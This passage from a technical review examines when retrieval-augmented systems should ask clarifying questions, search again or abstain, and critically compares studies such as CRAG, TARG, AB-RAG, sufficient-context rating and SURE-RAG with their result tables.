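Wang and Ai kept only conversations where staff asked at least one question, so every query had a relevant question available at the start. They took the irrelevant questions from other conversations, which makes them easier to recognise than plausible but useless questions about the right product. The simulation tests the risk of asking a bad question much better than the risk of asking an unnecessary one.

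### Predicting the need from the query alone

A system that measures coherence has to search before it can decide whether to ask. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot and Efficient Clarification Need Prediction in Conversational Search*, avoid this search with a classifier that reads only the query. They used a language model to create the training data without human labels. The model invented topics and a user's need for each one, then wrote a specific query for that need and an ambiguous version of it. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 2,500 specific and 2,500 ambiguous queries.

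The table gives accuracy and weighted F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each class and averages those scores, weighted by class size. The first row gives the scores for a rule that asks about every query, calculated here from the numbers of ambiguous and clear queries.

| Method | ClariQ: accuracy | ClariQ: F1 | AmbigNQ: accuracy | AmbigNQ: F1 | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
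| Always ask | 87.6% | 81.8 | 58.5% | 43.2 | – |
| Coherence | 69.1% | 70.3 | 47.1% | 45.5 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 56.9% | 63.9 | 43.0% | 32.0 | 0.5 |
| BERT, queries from GPT-4o-mini | 76.6% | 79.0 | 55.9% | 56.1 | 0.01 |
| BERT, queries from Llama 3.1 | 88.6% | 87.0 | 48.9% | 46.7 | 0.01 |
| BERT, 8,028 human-labelled questions | – | – | 65.3% | 65.6 | – |

The classifiers are fast, and each beats the coherence method on both datasets, but their results are weak compared with always asking. On ClariQ, the best classifier gets 265 of 299 queries right, and always asking gets 262. On AmbigNQ, both classifiers trained on synthetic queries are less accurate than always asking, although their F1 is higher because they recognise some of the clear questions.

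Always asking does so well on ClariQ because Lu and colleagues counted only level 1 as clear, which left 37 clear queries. Arabzadeh and colleagues also counted level 2 as clear, so the coherence results from the two studies aren't comparable. The earlier study's AUROC of 0.792 is also imprecise, with a margin of error of at least 0.11, because ClariQ's test set has only 62 queries.

A classifier given only the query also can't detect ambiguity that depends on the collection. For example, "When does the Cambridge office close?" is ambiguous if the company has two Cambridge offices, but not if it has one.

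### Different answers without different readings

AmbigNQ's labels are doubtful. It labels "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" ambiguous because the listed answers name a peak, a state and a country, but all of these describe the same place. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) proposes a stricter test, under which a query is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. "How should I organize my desk?" has many answers but isn't ambiguous. By this test, 206 AmbigNQ questions that earlier methods flagged as ambiguous are clear.

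The ARCHIVE system uses a small classifier to catch malformed queries such as "what is the". For the rest, a language model writes up to ten candidate answers, and another model estimates, for every pair, whether one answer implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A second classifier uses these estimates and the query to decide whether to ask the user. Two real readings of a query produce contradictions between groups of answers, whereas a single invented answer contradicts all the others. The researchers therefore trained this classifier to ignore contradictions that come from only one answer.

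The researchers built the QuireQA benchmark by relabelling 4,703 queries from four sources. On its factual questions, with Qwen2.5-14B generating the answers, ARCHIVE had an F1 of 61.3 for ambiguous questions and 85.7 for clear ones. The best results among the other methods were 50.9 and 72.4. A simple rule based on the number of different answers scored zero on the clear questions because it counted paraphrases as separate answers and flagged every question as ambiguous.

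Lee and colleagues report F1 scores of about 89 on the full benchmark, but many of its ambiguous queries are malformed and easy to spot. For well-formed queries with several readings, the F1 was 65.9, even with relevant passages supplied where available. The benchmark also leaves out questions whose answers depend on the user or the date, which a staff assistant would often receive. Conflicting documents can also produce contradictory answers, so a system like ARCHIVE might ask a pointless question about the mileage rate.

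### Needless questions and a small fine-tuned model

Language models don't reliably ask the user to clarify when they should. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on 575 ambiguous questions, with and without retrieved passages, and concluded that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions can make it ask too many. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, built ClariEdge, a dataset of 3,892 conversations for RAG systems, of which 1,071 end in an ambiguous query. Some queries are ambiguous because of the conversation, such as "this credit card" after the assistant has mentioned two. Others become ambiguous only after retrieval, as when a user asks about "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" and the passages describe Welsh, Breton and Cornish.

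Another 2,000 conversations end in a clear query. The remaining 821 are hard negatives, whose final query looks ambiguous but isn't. For example, "What are their capabilities?" is clear if the previous turn was about bots, and "Which one has the best battery life?" is a request to compare all the products under discussion.

At IBM, He and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on this data. The table gives the share of correct decisions on 383 test conversations.

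| Model | Ambiguous | Clear | Hard negatives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, prompted | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |

GPT-4o misses half of the ambiguous queries. GPT-5.6 Sol catches nearly all of them but asks a needless question about 27.5% of the ordinary clear queries. Because most queries in practice are clear, needless questions can outweigh the benefit of catching the ambiguous ones. If 50 of 1,000 queries were ambiguous, at these rates GPT-5.6 Sol would ask 47 useful questions and 261 needless ones, while the fine-tuned model would ask 46 useful questions and 5 needless ones.

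In the worked example, asking instead of answering reduced the loss by 2.5 per ambiguous query, and a needless question adds 1. GPT-5.6 Sol's questions would therefore reduce the loss by about 117 on ambiguous queries but add 261 on the others, so a system using it would do better never to ask. The fine-tuned model's questions would reduce the loss by about 114 and add 5.

The hard negatives explain much of this success. When He and colleagues removed them from the training data of a similar model, it learned to ask more often, which raised its accuracy on ambiguous queries from 84.6% to 97.1% but lowered its accuracy on hard negatives from 87.3% to 35.4%.

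The comparison favours the fine-tuned model, which could learn the dataset's labelling conventions from 3,509 examples. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 test conversations and disagreed on four, all among the 20 hard negatives. Since they agreed on only 80% of the hard negatives, the fine-tuned model's 96.2% must partly reflect one particular labelling convention.

After retrieval, the model was right in all 196 test cases, but this part of the test has no hard negatives. Annotators also wrote its ambiguous questions by naming a type of thing without saying which one, as in "What are the park's opening hours?", and the model may have learned to recognise that style. A similar model still scored 92.6% on banking and 90.2% on telecommunications, neither of which was in the training data, but the researchers built those tests in much the same way.

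### Questions grounded in the collection

A clarifying question can also offer a choice that the documents don't support. *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a model asked about season 17 of *Family Guy*, which the retrieved passages didn't mention. A user who chose that option would get no answer.

RAC retrieves passages first and writes a clarifying question from them. Kebir and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on queries, passages and human clarifying questions. They then created unfaithful questions by mixing the fine-tuned model's word choices with those of a model that hadn't seen the passages, and trained RAC to prefer the faithful question in each pair.

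On four datasets, the fine-tuned model's questions were closer to the reference questions than those of a model given only the query. On ClariQ, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, rose from 28.7 to 36.3. About four passages were enough for most of the gain, and random passages gave almost none. The extra training on faithfulness had a smaller effect. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting questions beat the earlier model's in 28% of ClariQ cases and lost in 23%, with the rest tied.

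For ClariQ and one other dataset, the researchers retrieved passages with a query rewritten to include the reference question. If they did this for the test queries too, the passages would have contained clues to that question, and the gains would be smaller in real use. RAC also treats every query as ambiguous, so it needs a separate component to decide when to ask.

Kebir and colleagues left the effect on later retrieval to future work. Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured it in *AGENT-CQ* for questions that language models write without seeing the passages. On ClariQ, these questions improved retrieval more than human-written ones did. In some of these tests, the users were language models that knew the real need behind the query and were told to cooperate, so replies from real people may help less.

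### One question or one answer per reading

The system can also answer every reading at once, as in "The office in Cambridge, England closes at 17:30 and the one in Massachusetts at 18:00," so that the user needs no second turn. If each answer has a 0.9 chance of being right, the expected loss in the worked example is 1 plus the effort of reading the extra answers, compared with 2 for asking. If each extra answer adds 0.3, the total is 1.9 for four readings and 2.2 for five, so answering them all is better for up to four readings and asking is better for five or more.

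He et al. use a similar cut-off in their reference questions. With two or three options, the system gives a short answer for each and asks which one the user meant. With four to eight, it lists only the names, and with more than eight, it asks an open question. They argue that many AmbigNQ questions need no clarification because one reply can include both answers. For example, a model asked who took control of the Italian government in 1922 can name both Mussolini and the Fascists.

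Answering every reading works only if the system finds them all. In the post-retrieval tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's clarifying questions covered an average of 63.9% of the expected options, and the fine-tuned model's covered 90.7%. A user whose reading is missing may mistake an answer to another reading for the answer to their question, whereas an open question would let them correct the system.

None of these studies compared the two approaches with real users. Asking has a clear advantage when the system is about to act, for example by booking a desk in one of the two Cambridge offices, because it can't sensibly act on both readings.

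## Searching again before giving up

For a query like the one about the mileage rate, a second search might find a dated policy that the first one missed. The user would only have to wait a little longer, so a system could search again before asking or abstaining. The second search may also find nothing new, or find a page that makes a wrong answer look better supported.

### Three actions from two thresholds

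*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CRAG, a rule that searches the web when the evidence is weak. Its evaluator, a small language model (T5, with 770 million parameters), works much like a reranker, giving each question-passage pair a score between −1 and 1. The researchers fine-tuned it on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They used passages from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject as good examples, although such passages don't always contain the answer, and similar but irrelevant search results as bad ones.

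The evaluator scores about ten passages per question, and the rule then chooses one of three actions:

- "Correct", if at least one passage scores above an upper threshold. The system splits the passages into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator, drops those below −0.5 and gives the language model the best five.
- "Incorrect", if every passage scores below a lower threshold. The system discards them all, has ChatGPT reduce the question to at most three keywords, searches the web and selects text from the results with the evaluator.
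- "Ambiguous", in all other cases. The system combines the refined passages with the web results.

Both conditions depend only on the highest of the ten scores, so CRAG doesn't use the margin between the top two. If two passages contradict each other and score 0.95 and 0.94, CRAG labels the retrieval correct. It labels a retrieval "ambiguous" when the top score is middling, whereas Iscan's rule for coding agents uses the term when the top two scores are close. CRAG also cannot abstain, so it answers regardless of what the web search returns.

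Yan and colleagues set the upper and lower thresholds by hand for each dataset: 0.59 and −0.99 for PopQA, 0.5 and −0.91 for health claims and science questions, and 0.95 and −0.91 for biographies. Because the lower threshold for PopQA is −0.99, a single passage scoring −0.98 stops the system from discarding the list.

### What the correction contributes

The main ablations used 1,399 PopQA questions about little-known subjects. The table shows the share of correct answers for two models, an ordinary LLaMA2-7B and a version that other researchers had trained to use retrieved text.

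| System | LLaMA2-7B | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Plain RAG, always with web results | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Always "correct" (refined passages only) | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| Always "incorrect" (web only) | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Always "ambiguous" (both) | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| CRAG | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| CRAG without refining the passages | 49.8% | 54.2% |

Yan and colleagues compare CRAG with plain RAG plus web results and attribute most of the gain to the correction mechanism. But that baseline doesn't refine its passages, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of refinement from the effect of choosing an action. Always using both refined sources is a fairer baseline, and choosing an action for each question beats it by 2.2 and 1.8 points. Removing refinement lowers CRAG's score by more than five points and, with the ordinary model, leaves it slightly below plain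 RAG.

Discarding the passages matters least. When the researchers treated all "incorrect" cases as "ambiguous", accuracy fell by 0.5 and 0.3 points, or about seven and four questions. An operator who adds a second source could therefore keep the first list of passages, as long as something filters it.

Yalavarthi (2026) reran the method in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, using the same evaluator but a different language model (Phi-3-mini) and Wikipedia instead of Google. The results for each action come from a run without the extra search.

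| Action | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% |

If the system answered only the "correct" group, it would have a selective risk of 21.9% at 54.4% coverage, compared with 45.6% for answering everything. The evaluator's score is therefore useful for abstention, though CRAG doesn't use it that way. Surprisingly, the model did better on the "incorrect" group, where it had no passages, than on the group with doubtful passages. This was partly because the "incorrect" group included questions about countries and sports that the model could often answer from memory.

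Searching Wikipedia raised accuracy in the "ambiguous" group from 19.3% to 23.0%, or 14 more right answers. But overall accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.2%, so about 30 right answers must have been lost elsewhere, and Yalavarthi doesn't explain where. The evaluator also transferred badly to science questions. With the PopQA thresholds, it put 88.3% of them in the "ambiguous" group, which would trigger another search each time. An analysis of nine examples suggests that the evaluator mostly matches names, which science questions often lack.

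### Deciding before the first search

A system can also ask whether it needs documents at all. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, propose TARG, which has the language model draft the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer without any documents. It computes an uncertainty for each token, averages the 20 values and retrieves if the average U exceeds a threshold. There are three versions of the signal:

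- entropy: −Σ π log π, summed over the probabilities π of all possible next tokens
- margin: exp(−g / 3), where g is the gap between the raw scores of the two likeliest next tokens
- variance: 1 minus the share of five random drafts that have the most common token in that position

This margin compares two possible next words and is unrelated to s1 − s2, which compares two passages. The system computes it before any search. A margin of 0 gives an uncertainty of 1, and a margin of 9 gives 0.05. A small margin can mean that the model gives two dates similar scores, but it can also mean that the model could begin the same answer with "The" or "It".

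A threshold on U is equivalent to a threshold on the average gap for one token but not for several, although Wang and colleagues state the equivalence without this restriction. For example, two tokens with gaps of 3 and 3 have an average gap of 3 and a U of 0.37, while two with gaps of 0 and 9 have a larger average, 4.5, but also a larger U, 0.52. The formula gives extra weight to single doubtful tokens, which may well be an advantage, since one doubtful token can be the date the user asked for.

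The table shows results on Natural Questions. Accuracy is the share of exact matches. The added time is relative to never retrieving, which took 3.3 seconds per question with Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Strategy | Qwen: accuracy | Retrieved | Added time | Llama: accuracy | Retrieved | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 38.8% | 0% | – | 53.8% | 0% | – |
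| Always retrieve | 37.4% | 100% | 2.92 s | 48.6% | 100% | 1.25 s |
| Entropy | 39.6% | 4.6% | 0.96 s | 55.4% | 13.2% | 0.18 s |
| Margin | 39.6% | 30.4% | 1.30 s | 57.6% | 0.8% | 0.01 s |
| Variance | 38.6% | 1.2% | 0.29 s | 56.8% | 2.6% | 0.06 s |

The Llama gains can't come from retrieval alone. Retrieving for 0.8% of questions can change at most 0.8% of the answers, yet accuracy with the margin signal rises by 3.8 points. On TriviaQA, it rises by 3.0 points with retrieval for 0.1% of questions. Something else must differ between the runs, such as the prompt or the questions.

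Among questions where the model was uncertain, retrieval spoiled more answers than it corrected in five of six combinations of model and dataset. This casts further doubt on TARG, which assumes that retrieval helps on average in such cases. For Llama on Natural Questions, the corrected answers made up 5.8% of all questions and the spoiled ones 10.2%. Together, these are 16% of questions, but the same threshold supposedly triggered retrieval for only 0.8%.

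Always retrieving did worse than never retrieving on all three main datasets, with both models. The models could answer many of the questions without retrieval, and the retrieved passages often interfered. TARG suits questions that the model could plausibly answer from memory. It is less suited to questions about a company's handbook, which the model was not trained on. If asked about parental leave, the model might confidently draft a figure typical of other employers, and TARG would then skip a search that was needed.

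TARG's thresholds also transferred badly. With Llama and a second retriever, the threshold chosen on Natural Questions gave 68.2% on TriviaQA. Retuning raised this to 83.6%, while always retrieving gave 66.8%.

### More passages for harder questions

AB-RAG, which Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, developed on a single laptop, adjusts the number of passages to the question. The system answers from five passages and computes a confidence. If that is below 0.6, it adds the next five and answers again, for at most three rounds. The confidence is

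0.7 × S₁ + 0.05 × S₂ + 0.25 × S₃

S₁ measures the model's certainty. For models whose token probabilities aren't available, it is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the most common one. S₂ is the similarity between the answer and the evidence, and S₃ is the variance of the reranker's scores once they are rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so S₃ can add at most 0.0625. If two of three samples agree, the confidence is at most 0.467 + 0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.579, which is below the threshold of 0.6. If all three agree, it is at least 0.7. With these weights, passing the threshold therefore requires three identical answers, and the retrieval scores never affect the decision. The published runs may have used other weights, because some questions passed a threshold of 0.90 and the confidence can't exceed 0.8125 with these.

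Kamthan compared AB-RAG with a fixed number of passages on 200 questions per test.

| Model and dataset | Fixed | AB-RAG | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, HotpotQA | 34.5% | 34.5% | 1.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 39.5% | 45.0% | 1.90 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 32.5% | 33.0% | 1.36 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 35.5% | 40.0% | 1.81 |

The two larger gains are promising but uncertain, since both 95% confidence intervals for AB-RAG include the fixed system's score. It is also unclear how many passages the fixed system retrieved. The cost estimates list ten, but in the three tests where one can check, its accuracy equals that of AB-RAG's first round, which uses five. If the fixed system also used only five, retrieving ten or fifteen for every question might have produced the same gains.

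On TriviaQA, the reranked list contained 67.0% of the needed passages in its top five, 80.3% in its top ten and 88.4% in its top twenty, so a second round could add many of the missing passages. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the average number of rounds from 1.81 to 2.88, but accuracy stayed at 40.0%.

The answers that never reached the threshold are more useful for deciding when to give up. On TriviaQA, 61 of Haiku's answers were still below 0.6 after the third round, and all were wrong. Abstaining on them would lower the selective risk from 60.0% to 42.4% at 69.5% coverage. Exact match somewhat exaggerates how well low confidence identifies wrong answers, because it marks "Wichita, Kansas" wrong when the reference is "Wichita", and samples that differ only in wording also count as disagreement. With Llama, 22.2% of the low-confidence answers were right.

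### Predicting whether retrieval will help

The studies above infer the need for documents from low confidence. Dado and colleagues predicted the benefit itself, defined as

gain = log(answer quality with passages / answer quality without passages)

A positive gain means that the passages improve the answer. Measures based on retrieval scores mostly had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual gain. The highest correlations were 0.50 for the model that read the question and passages, 0.61 for the one that used the language model's internal state, and 0.89 for the one that read both answers and the passages.

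The researchers then used the passages only when the predicted gain was positive. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of the answers, from 0 to 1, with Falcon3-10B as the language model and BM25 as the retriever. The oracle always picks the better of the two answers.

| Strategy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use passages | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always use passages | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
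| Predict from question and passages | 0.495 | 0.529 | 0.770 |
| Predict from internal state | 0.501 | 0.528 | 0.781 |
| Predict from both answers | 0.496 | 0.533 | 0.778 |
| Oracle | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

Using passages helps on all three datasets, whereas it hurt in the TARG experiments. Whether retrieval is a good default therefore depends on the collection, the retriever and the model. The predictors close at most about 30% of the gap between always using passages and the oracle, and at most 13% on HotpotQA. Gains were generally smaller with E5, a stronger retriever that returns fewer distracting passages.

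These predictors need the passages as input, so they don't save any searches. They also need labels, and the researchers trained them on 24,000 questions per dataset. They predict the benefit of a first search compared with the model's memory. No predictor in the studies covered here estimates whether a second search will improve on the first, which a system would need to decide whether to search again when the margin is small.

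### What a second search does to the margin

A system can search further by going deeper into the same ranked list, as AB-RAG does. The extra passages may help the language model, but they rank below the first two, so s1, s2 and the margin stay the same. To change the margin, the system needs new candidates from another source or a reworded query.

If a new passage has score x, there are three possibilities:

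- x ≤ s2: the margin stays the same
- s2 < x ≤ s1: the margin shrinks to s1 − x
- x > s1: the new passage leads, and the margin becomes x − s1

The margin grows only if the new passage outscores the old top passage by more than the old top passage outscored the runner-up. The scores must be comparable, so the system should use the same model to score old and new passages against the original question.

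For the mileage rate, the handbook's two undated pages scored 0.82 and 0.81. If a search of the finance department's files returns a dated policy at 0.88, the margin rises from 0.01 to 0.06, and the date resolves the conflict. More recall helps here because the deciding passage was missing. It can also help with questions that need several documents, such as when a system first finds Arnold Schwarzenegger and then searches for his wife.

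For parental leave, searching again finds more copies of the 90-day rule. A copy that scores 0.82 reduces the margin to zero, even though the answer was already right. A system that kept searching until the margin grew would use all its allowed searches on one of its easiest questions. Removing near-duplicates before computing the margin avoids this.

A distractor is worse because it can make the result look more decisive than the right policy would. For example, a web search for the mileage rate could return another employer's policy with a score of 0.90, which would raise the margin to 0.08. CRAG's web search makes sense for facts about public figures, but a staff assistant should search only sources that have authority over the question, and it still needs to check the text itself.

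### When to stop

The cost comparison for clarifying questions extends to searches. Take the same penalties of 10 for a wrong answer and 3 for abstaining, and add an invented penalty of 0.2 for the delay of one more search. For the mileage rate, p is about 0.5, so abstaining is better than answering. If the search has a chance f of finding a passage that raises p to 0.95, and the system abstains otherwise, then

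expected penalty = 0.2 + f × 0.5 + (1 − f) × 3

This expected penalty is below 3 when f is more than 0.08. With f = 0.3 it is 2.45, so the search is worthwhile. But each failed search makes it less likely that the passage exists. If f falls to 0.1 for the second search and 0.03 for the third, the system should stop after two searches.

The calculation does not include the harm a search can do. If the search also has a 5% chance of finding a distractor that leads to a confident wrong answer, the expected penalty for the first attempt rises to 2.80. If that chance is above about 8%, abstaining at once is better.

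Retries also weaken the answer threshold, because each round gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If 5% of wrong answers pass in each round, independently, about 14% pass within three rounds. A similar problem appeared when Wang and colleagues had TARG recheck its uncertainty during the answer. At one threshold, the share of questions that triggered retrieval rose from 6.2% to 88.2% and the time per question rose from about 4 to 21 seconds, while accuracy fell from 39.0% to 38.8%. An operator should therefore calibrate the threshold on the output of the whole loop, including retries.

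These results suggest the following rule, which nobody has yet tested as a whole:

1. Answer if the confidence reaches the calibrated threshold.
2. If the passages fit different readings of the query, ask the user.
3. Otherwise search again, but only if the next search uses a new source, a new wording or a greater depth, and the budget allows it.
4. Remove near-duplicates, rescore all candidates against the original question and return to step 1.
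5. Stop early if a search adds no new passage to the prompt.
6. When the budget runs out, ask if the user could supply the missing fact at an acceptable cost. If not, abstain and list the sources searched.

One or two extra searches are a reasonable budget to start with, because later rounds added little on TriviaQA. The operator can then log how often each round turns an abstention into a right answer and how often into a wrong one, and use these rates to replace the guesses for f and the risk of harm.

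## Reading the evidence instead of its scores

A system that searches again still has to decide whether it now has enough evidence to answer. Scores alone aren't enough to decide this in the handbook example, where the parental-leave, Cambridge and mileage queries have identical lists of scores. Several methods therefore have a model read the passages first.

### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues call the context sufficient if the retrieved text supports at least one plausible answer to the question. The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live queries, but a page with an outdated mileage rate can also count as sufficient.

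*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient to answer the question. A passage about broken links and mistyped addresses is on topic and could well get a high score, but it isn't sufficient because it doesn't identify the laboratory.

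By this definition, the handbook's context is sufficient for parental leave and insufficient for the gym. It is also insufficient for the mileage rate, because contradictory information doesn't count as sufficient. The Cambridge query is harder to classify because the paper's rule for ambiguous queries requires the context to show which reading is meant. Yet in the paper's own example of the two Mias, the context counts as sufficient without doing so. Even perfectly accurate yes-or-no labels would put the gym and the mileage rate in the same group, although a second search is more likely to help with the mileage rate.

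### The automatic rater

To automate the decision, the researchers gave a language model the question and the passages and asked whether the context was sufficient. They compared its answers with human labels for 115 question-context pairs, many of which included closely related text that didn't answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels in 93.0% of cases when its prompt included one worked example, and in 87.0% without the example. With only 115 pairs, its true accuracy with the example could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 97%.

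FLAMe, a cheaper 24-billion-parameter model, reached 87.8%. It accepts only short inputs, so the researchers split the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and called the whole context sufficient if any one chunk was. This method can wrongly rate a context insufficient when the question needs two facts from different chunks. It can also miss the contradiction between the two mileage pages if they fall into different chunks, because each page gives a rate and looks sufficient on its own.

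### Answers with and without enough evidence

The table shows how five models handled the 115 pairs, divided by the human labels.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
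| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

If Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only when a perfect rater judged the context sufficient, its selective risk would still be 14.5%. Claude's would be 3.6%, although these figures are based on only 63 questions.

A model can also answer wrongly more often with insufficient passages than with none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones.

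Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would still lose some correct answers. GPT-4o correctly answered 59.5% of the HotpotQA questions that the rater judged to have insufficient context. Sometimes the model could answer without the passages, or could combine a fact from them with one it had learned in training. A guess also has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question.

Whether these answers are worth giving depends on the penalties. Among the 115 pairs, GPT-4o answered 20 of the questions with insufficient context and got 12 (60%) right. An operator whose threshold under Chow's rule is 0.9 should abstain on this group, while one with a threshold of 0.5 should answer.

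### Combining the verdict with the model's confidence

Joren and colleagues therefore use the verdict as one of two inputs. The other is the model's own confidence, c. For Gemini and GPT, the prompt asks for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and c is the higher probability. For open models, the system samples 20 answers and has the model check them five times. A logistic regression combines c with the verdict S, which is 1 for sufficient and 0 for insufficient:

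score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c + w₂S))

The system answers if the score reaches a threshold. Because S has only two values, this is the same as using two thresholds on c, where the threshold for sufficient context is lower by w₂ / w₁. With invented weights of w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1, the system might require a confidence of 0.60 when the context is sufficient and 0.85 when it isn't.

Compared with using confidence alone, the method raised the accuracy of the answers given by 2 to 10 percentage points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, but the gains varied by dataset and coverage:

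- Gemma on HotpotQA gained more than 10 points at the strictest thresholds.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA gained more than 5 points at about 70% coverage.
- Gemma on MuSiQue gained nothing, because the regression gave the verdict a weight of zero.

The researchers attribute the last result to Gemma's low accuracy on MuSiQue (18.4%), which leaves little for the verdict to add. FLAMe's chunks may also have contributed, since MuSiQue questions need facts from several passages.

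The experiment doesn't compare the verdict with retrieval scores. Veselý's tests did, but with a different judge. In those tests, a predictor based mainly on scores beat the model that read the pages, and combining the two worked best.

A system can also search again when it judges the passages insufficient. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that checks the passages together with a draft answer and identifies what is missing. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies, and the passages cover only the first two, the product searches again for words such as "rashes". It answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly when it had to choose among four collections. The comparison with ordinary RAG doesn't isolate the effect of the sufficiency check, because the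 product also plans and rewrites its searches.

### Support and refutation, passage by passage

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, check a draft answer against each passage. A small cross-encoder reads the question, one claim from the answer and one passage, and gives three probabilities: that the passage supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. In the handbook example, the highest of the three might look like this:

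| Draft answer | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave is 90 days | Supports, 0.95 | Supports, 0.94 |
| The mileage rate is 40 cents | Supports, 0.95 | Refutes, 0.92 |
| The company pays for a gym | Neither, 0.97 | Neither, 0.96 |

These numbers separate three queries with the same top-two margin of 0.01. The Cambridge query would probably look like the mileage-rate query, because the page for one office seems to refute the other's closing time. The system would need another check to determine that it should ask the user.

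Taking the highest support for each answer would accept the 40 cents. Averaging can hide a clear refutation among many neutral passages. SURE-RAG instead computes several features from the whole set, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation, the disagreement between passages and the share of claims with support. It can also include the retriever's uncertainty. A logistic regression uses these features to classify the answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. The final confidence is

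s = P(supported) − β × u

where u is a penalty that grows with disagreement, conflict, missing support and other signs of uncertainty. The system answers only if "supported" is the likeliest class and s reaches the threshold τ. Suppose β is 0.4, τ is 0.7 and P(supported) is 0.80. With u = 0.05, s is 0.78 and the system answers. With u = 0.5, s is 0.60 and it abstains. Qiu and colleagues chose β and τ on a separate development set.

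The test set contains 4,026 examples made from HotpotQA by removing needed passages, replacing them with similar or irrelevant ones, or changing the answer so that the passages contradict it. SURE-RAG had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three classes) of 0.895, which rose to 0.908 after calibration. Averaging the passage probabilities gave 0.652. On a matched sample, GPT-4o as a judge scored 0.728.

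| Method | Risk at 30% coverage | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest passage probability | 31.8% | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Average passage probability | 25.9% | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| SURE-RAG | 16.4% | 36.0% | 54.6% |

An error here is an answer that the evidence doesn't support. The advantage disappears at 70% coverage, but the published figures suggest that only about a third of the examples have full support. If so, even a perfect score would have a risk of about 52% at that coverage, and the results there are of little use for comparing the methods.

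### A shortcut in the retrieval scores

Building test sets this way can introduce patterns that reveal the answer. In a pilot with scientific claims, a baseline that used only word overlap scored 1.4 times as high as SURE-RAG, so Qiu and colleagues kept that dataset only as a warning. On the HotpotQA set, the same baseline reached 68% of SURE-RAG's score.

The retrieval scores were another possible shortcut, because they came from the construction of the examples and not from an actual search. Macro-F1 fell from 0.895 to 0.837 without them and to 0.835 with BM25 scores in their place. The researchers conclude that the retrieval scores aren't the main reason for the result, since 0.837 is still far above the 0.652 for averaging.

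Without the constructed retrieval scores, SURE-RAG's extra features add nothing measurable over a better baseline. That baseline, a version of SURE-RAG that uses only pooled passage probabilities, scored 0.838. A cross-encoder that reads the question, answer and all passages together scored 0.889, higher than SURE-RAG without the constructed scores.

The test also provides little evidence about conflicting documents, because in the examples with a refutation, the passages contradict an altered answer rather than each other. This may be why removing the conflict feature made no difference (0.896) and removing the disagreement feature slightly improved the result (0.906). On HaluBench, a set of more natural answers, SURE-RAG's F1 for detecting unsafe answers was only 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o.

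### Evidence with no rivals nearby

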